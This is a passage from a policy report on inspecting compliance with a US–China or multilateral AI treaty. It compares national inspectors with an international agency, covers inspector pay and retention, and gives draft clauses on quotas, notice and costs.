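Two teams at the Alva Myrdal Centre's research event in April 2026 compared these models using the centre's data on 99 verification mechanisms in past agreements. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) found that national inspectors were used in 95 per cent of the mechanisms in bilateral treaties, while institutions did the inspecting in 47 per cent of those in multilateral treaties. Institutions also used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often. The team recommends a new agency for a multilateral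 AI treaty, which would rely mainly on continuous monitoring and visit when something looks wrong.

Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026), in *Who Watches?*, give the underlying count for bilateral treaties as 58 of 61 mechanisms. They also found that institutions carried out nine of the 13 challenge verifications, the kind most likely to be hostile. They propose beginning with bilateral oversight and building an international inspectorate over the longer term.

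The data count treaty provisions, so they show what negotiators chose but not how often anyone used the provisions or whether they worked. The best-known bilateral treaties were all between the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia, so the 95 per cent may reflect the habits of one pair of governments. Still, the pattern makes practical sense, because two countries can inspect each other with little administration, whereas a hundred countries could hardly arrange visits to one another.

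For an agreement between the United States and China, national inspectors are a better choice at first than an international agency. Each government would trust its own people's reports and could start hiring without waiting for a new organisation. However, the host will suspect national inspectors of spying, and can dismiss their findings as politically motivated more easily than an agency's.

If more countries joined the agreement, they could send mixed teams. Under START I, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine could inspect American sites together, with places on the team in proportion to the number of facilities in each country. The United States also inspected conventional forces jointly with its NATO allies, which saved money.

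### Pay, and keeping staff to the end

Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior machine learning engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. They expect AI companies to try to hire the same people as the inspectorate.

The pay gap would add little to the budget, because most of a visit consists of counting servers, reading labels and meters, and checking seals, which a good data-centre technician can do. If only two members of each ten-person team are AI specialists, paying every specialist $3 million a year would add $76 million over five years, or about 5 per cent of the high estimate. Government pay scales are a bigger obstacle, because few ministries could pay an inspector many times what the minister earns. A company could second its specialists to the inspectorate and keep paying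 part of their salaries, but that company might be a competitor of the one under inspection. A rule against inspecting competitors would not help much, since nearly every large AI company competes with the others.

A known end date makes recruitment even harder, and staff start looking for their next job well before the last inspection. The OPCW limits service to seven years, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues say this already drives experienced people out. In a five-year inspectorate, everyone's job would end at the same time.

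Because the quota falls, the agency would not need to replace every inspector who leaves. If a fifth leave each year, the first 40 would shrink to 32 by the second year, when the schedule requires 30 inspectors, and the agency would recruit only about six replacements over the whole period. If two-fifths leave each year because AI companies are hiring, it would need about 28 replacements, each of whom might take months to prepare. A bonus paid after the final visit or a guaranteed post to return to would give people a reason to stay. Military staff are easier to keep, since they expect to rotate between postings.

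As the INF work shrank, the On-Site Inspection Agency moved its inspectors to START I and other new treaties. An AI inspectorate could not count on new treaties to occupy its staff, so a government might do better to place it inside an existing agency that has other work for them.

### Draft wording for quotas, notice and costs

This text sets the inspection period in the survival clause at 60 months and uses the quotas from the schedule above. The parties would need to adjust these numbers after exchanging lists of sites. Unused visits lapse at the end of each year, because a side that saved them up could send a dozen teams at once. The clause on payment disputes prevents a host from refusing entry over an unpaid fuel bill.

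1. **Quotas.** In an inspection period of 60 months, the other Parties together may make 40 short-notice inspections in the withdrawing state in the first year, 30 in each of the second and third years, and 20 in each of the fourth and fifth. Unused inspections lapse at the end of each year. If a refusal lengthens the period, the fifth-year rate applies to the added days.

2. **Repeat visits.** Inspectors may visit the same site up to four times a year. A team may inspect a second site served by the same point of entry before it leaves the country. Each site counts as one inspection.

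3. **Notice.** The inspecting Party shall give at least 16 hours' notice of a team's arrival. The team leader shall name the site between four and 24 hours after landing. The host shall bring the team to the site within 12 hours of the naming.

4. **Records and chips.** From the first notice until the team leaves the country, the host shall preserve all job logs, power readings and camera recordings at its declared sites. Within one hour of the naming, it shall stop all movement of AI chips into or out of the named site.

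5. **Points of entry.** Each Party shall provide three points of entry and a standing flight clearance for inspection aircraft. Sanctions and travel restrictions shall not apply to inspectors, their aircraft or payments under this Article.

6. **Inspectors.** Each Party may list up to 100 inspectors. Within 30 days of receiving the list, the host shall issue multiple-entry visas valid until the inspection period ends. It shall issue visas to replacements within 48 hours of their application. The host may reject an individual, but shall accept enough names to keep at least 50 inspectors on the list.

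7. **Teams.** A team shall have no more than ten members, at least two of whom speak the host's language.

8. **Equipment.** The team shall bring two identical sets of any electronic equipment. The host may choose one set to keep and examine. It shall let the team use the other without opening or altering it.

9. **Disruption.** Inspectors shall not require more than 1 per cent of a site's AI chips to be off at the same time. The host may choose to switch off more in order to answer a question.

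10. **Costs.** The inspecting Party shall pay its inspectors, their international travel, and fuel and servicing for their aircraft. The host shall pay for escorts, meals, lodging, transport within its territory and aircraft parking. It shall also pay any compensation that it owes to the owner of a site.

11. **Accounts.** The Parties shall exchange itemised accounts every six months for goods and services that one has supplied at the other's expense. Comparable items cancel out, and the Party that owes the difference shall pay it within 30 days of receiving a bill. A dispute over payment does not entitle a host to delay or refuse an inspection. This paragraph remains binding until the Parties have settled every account.
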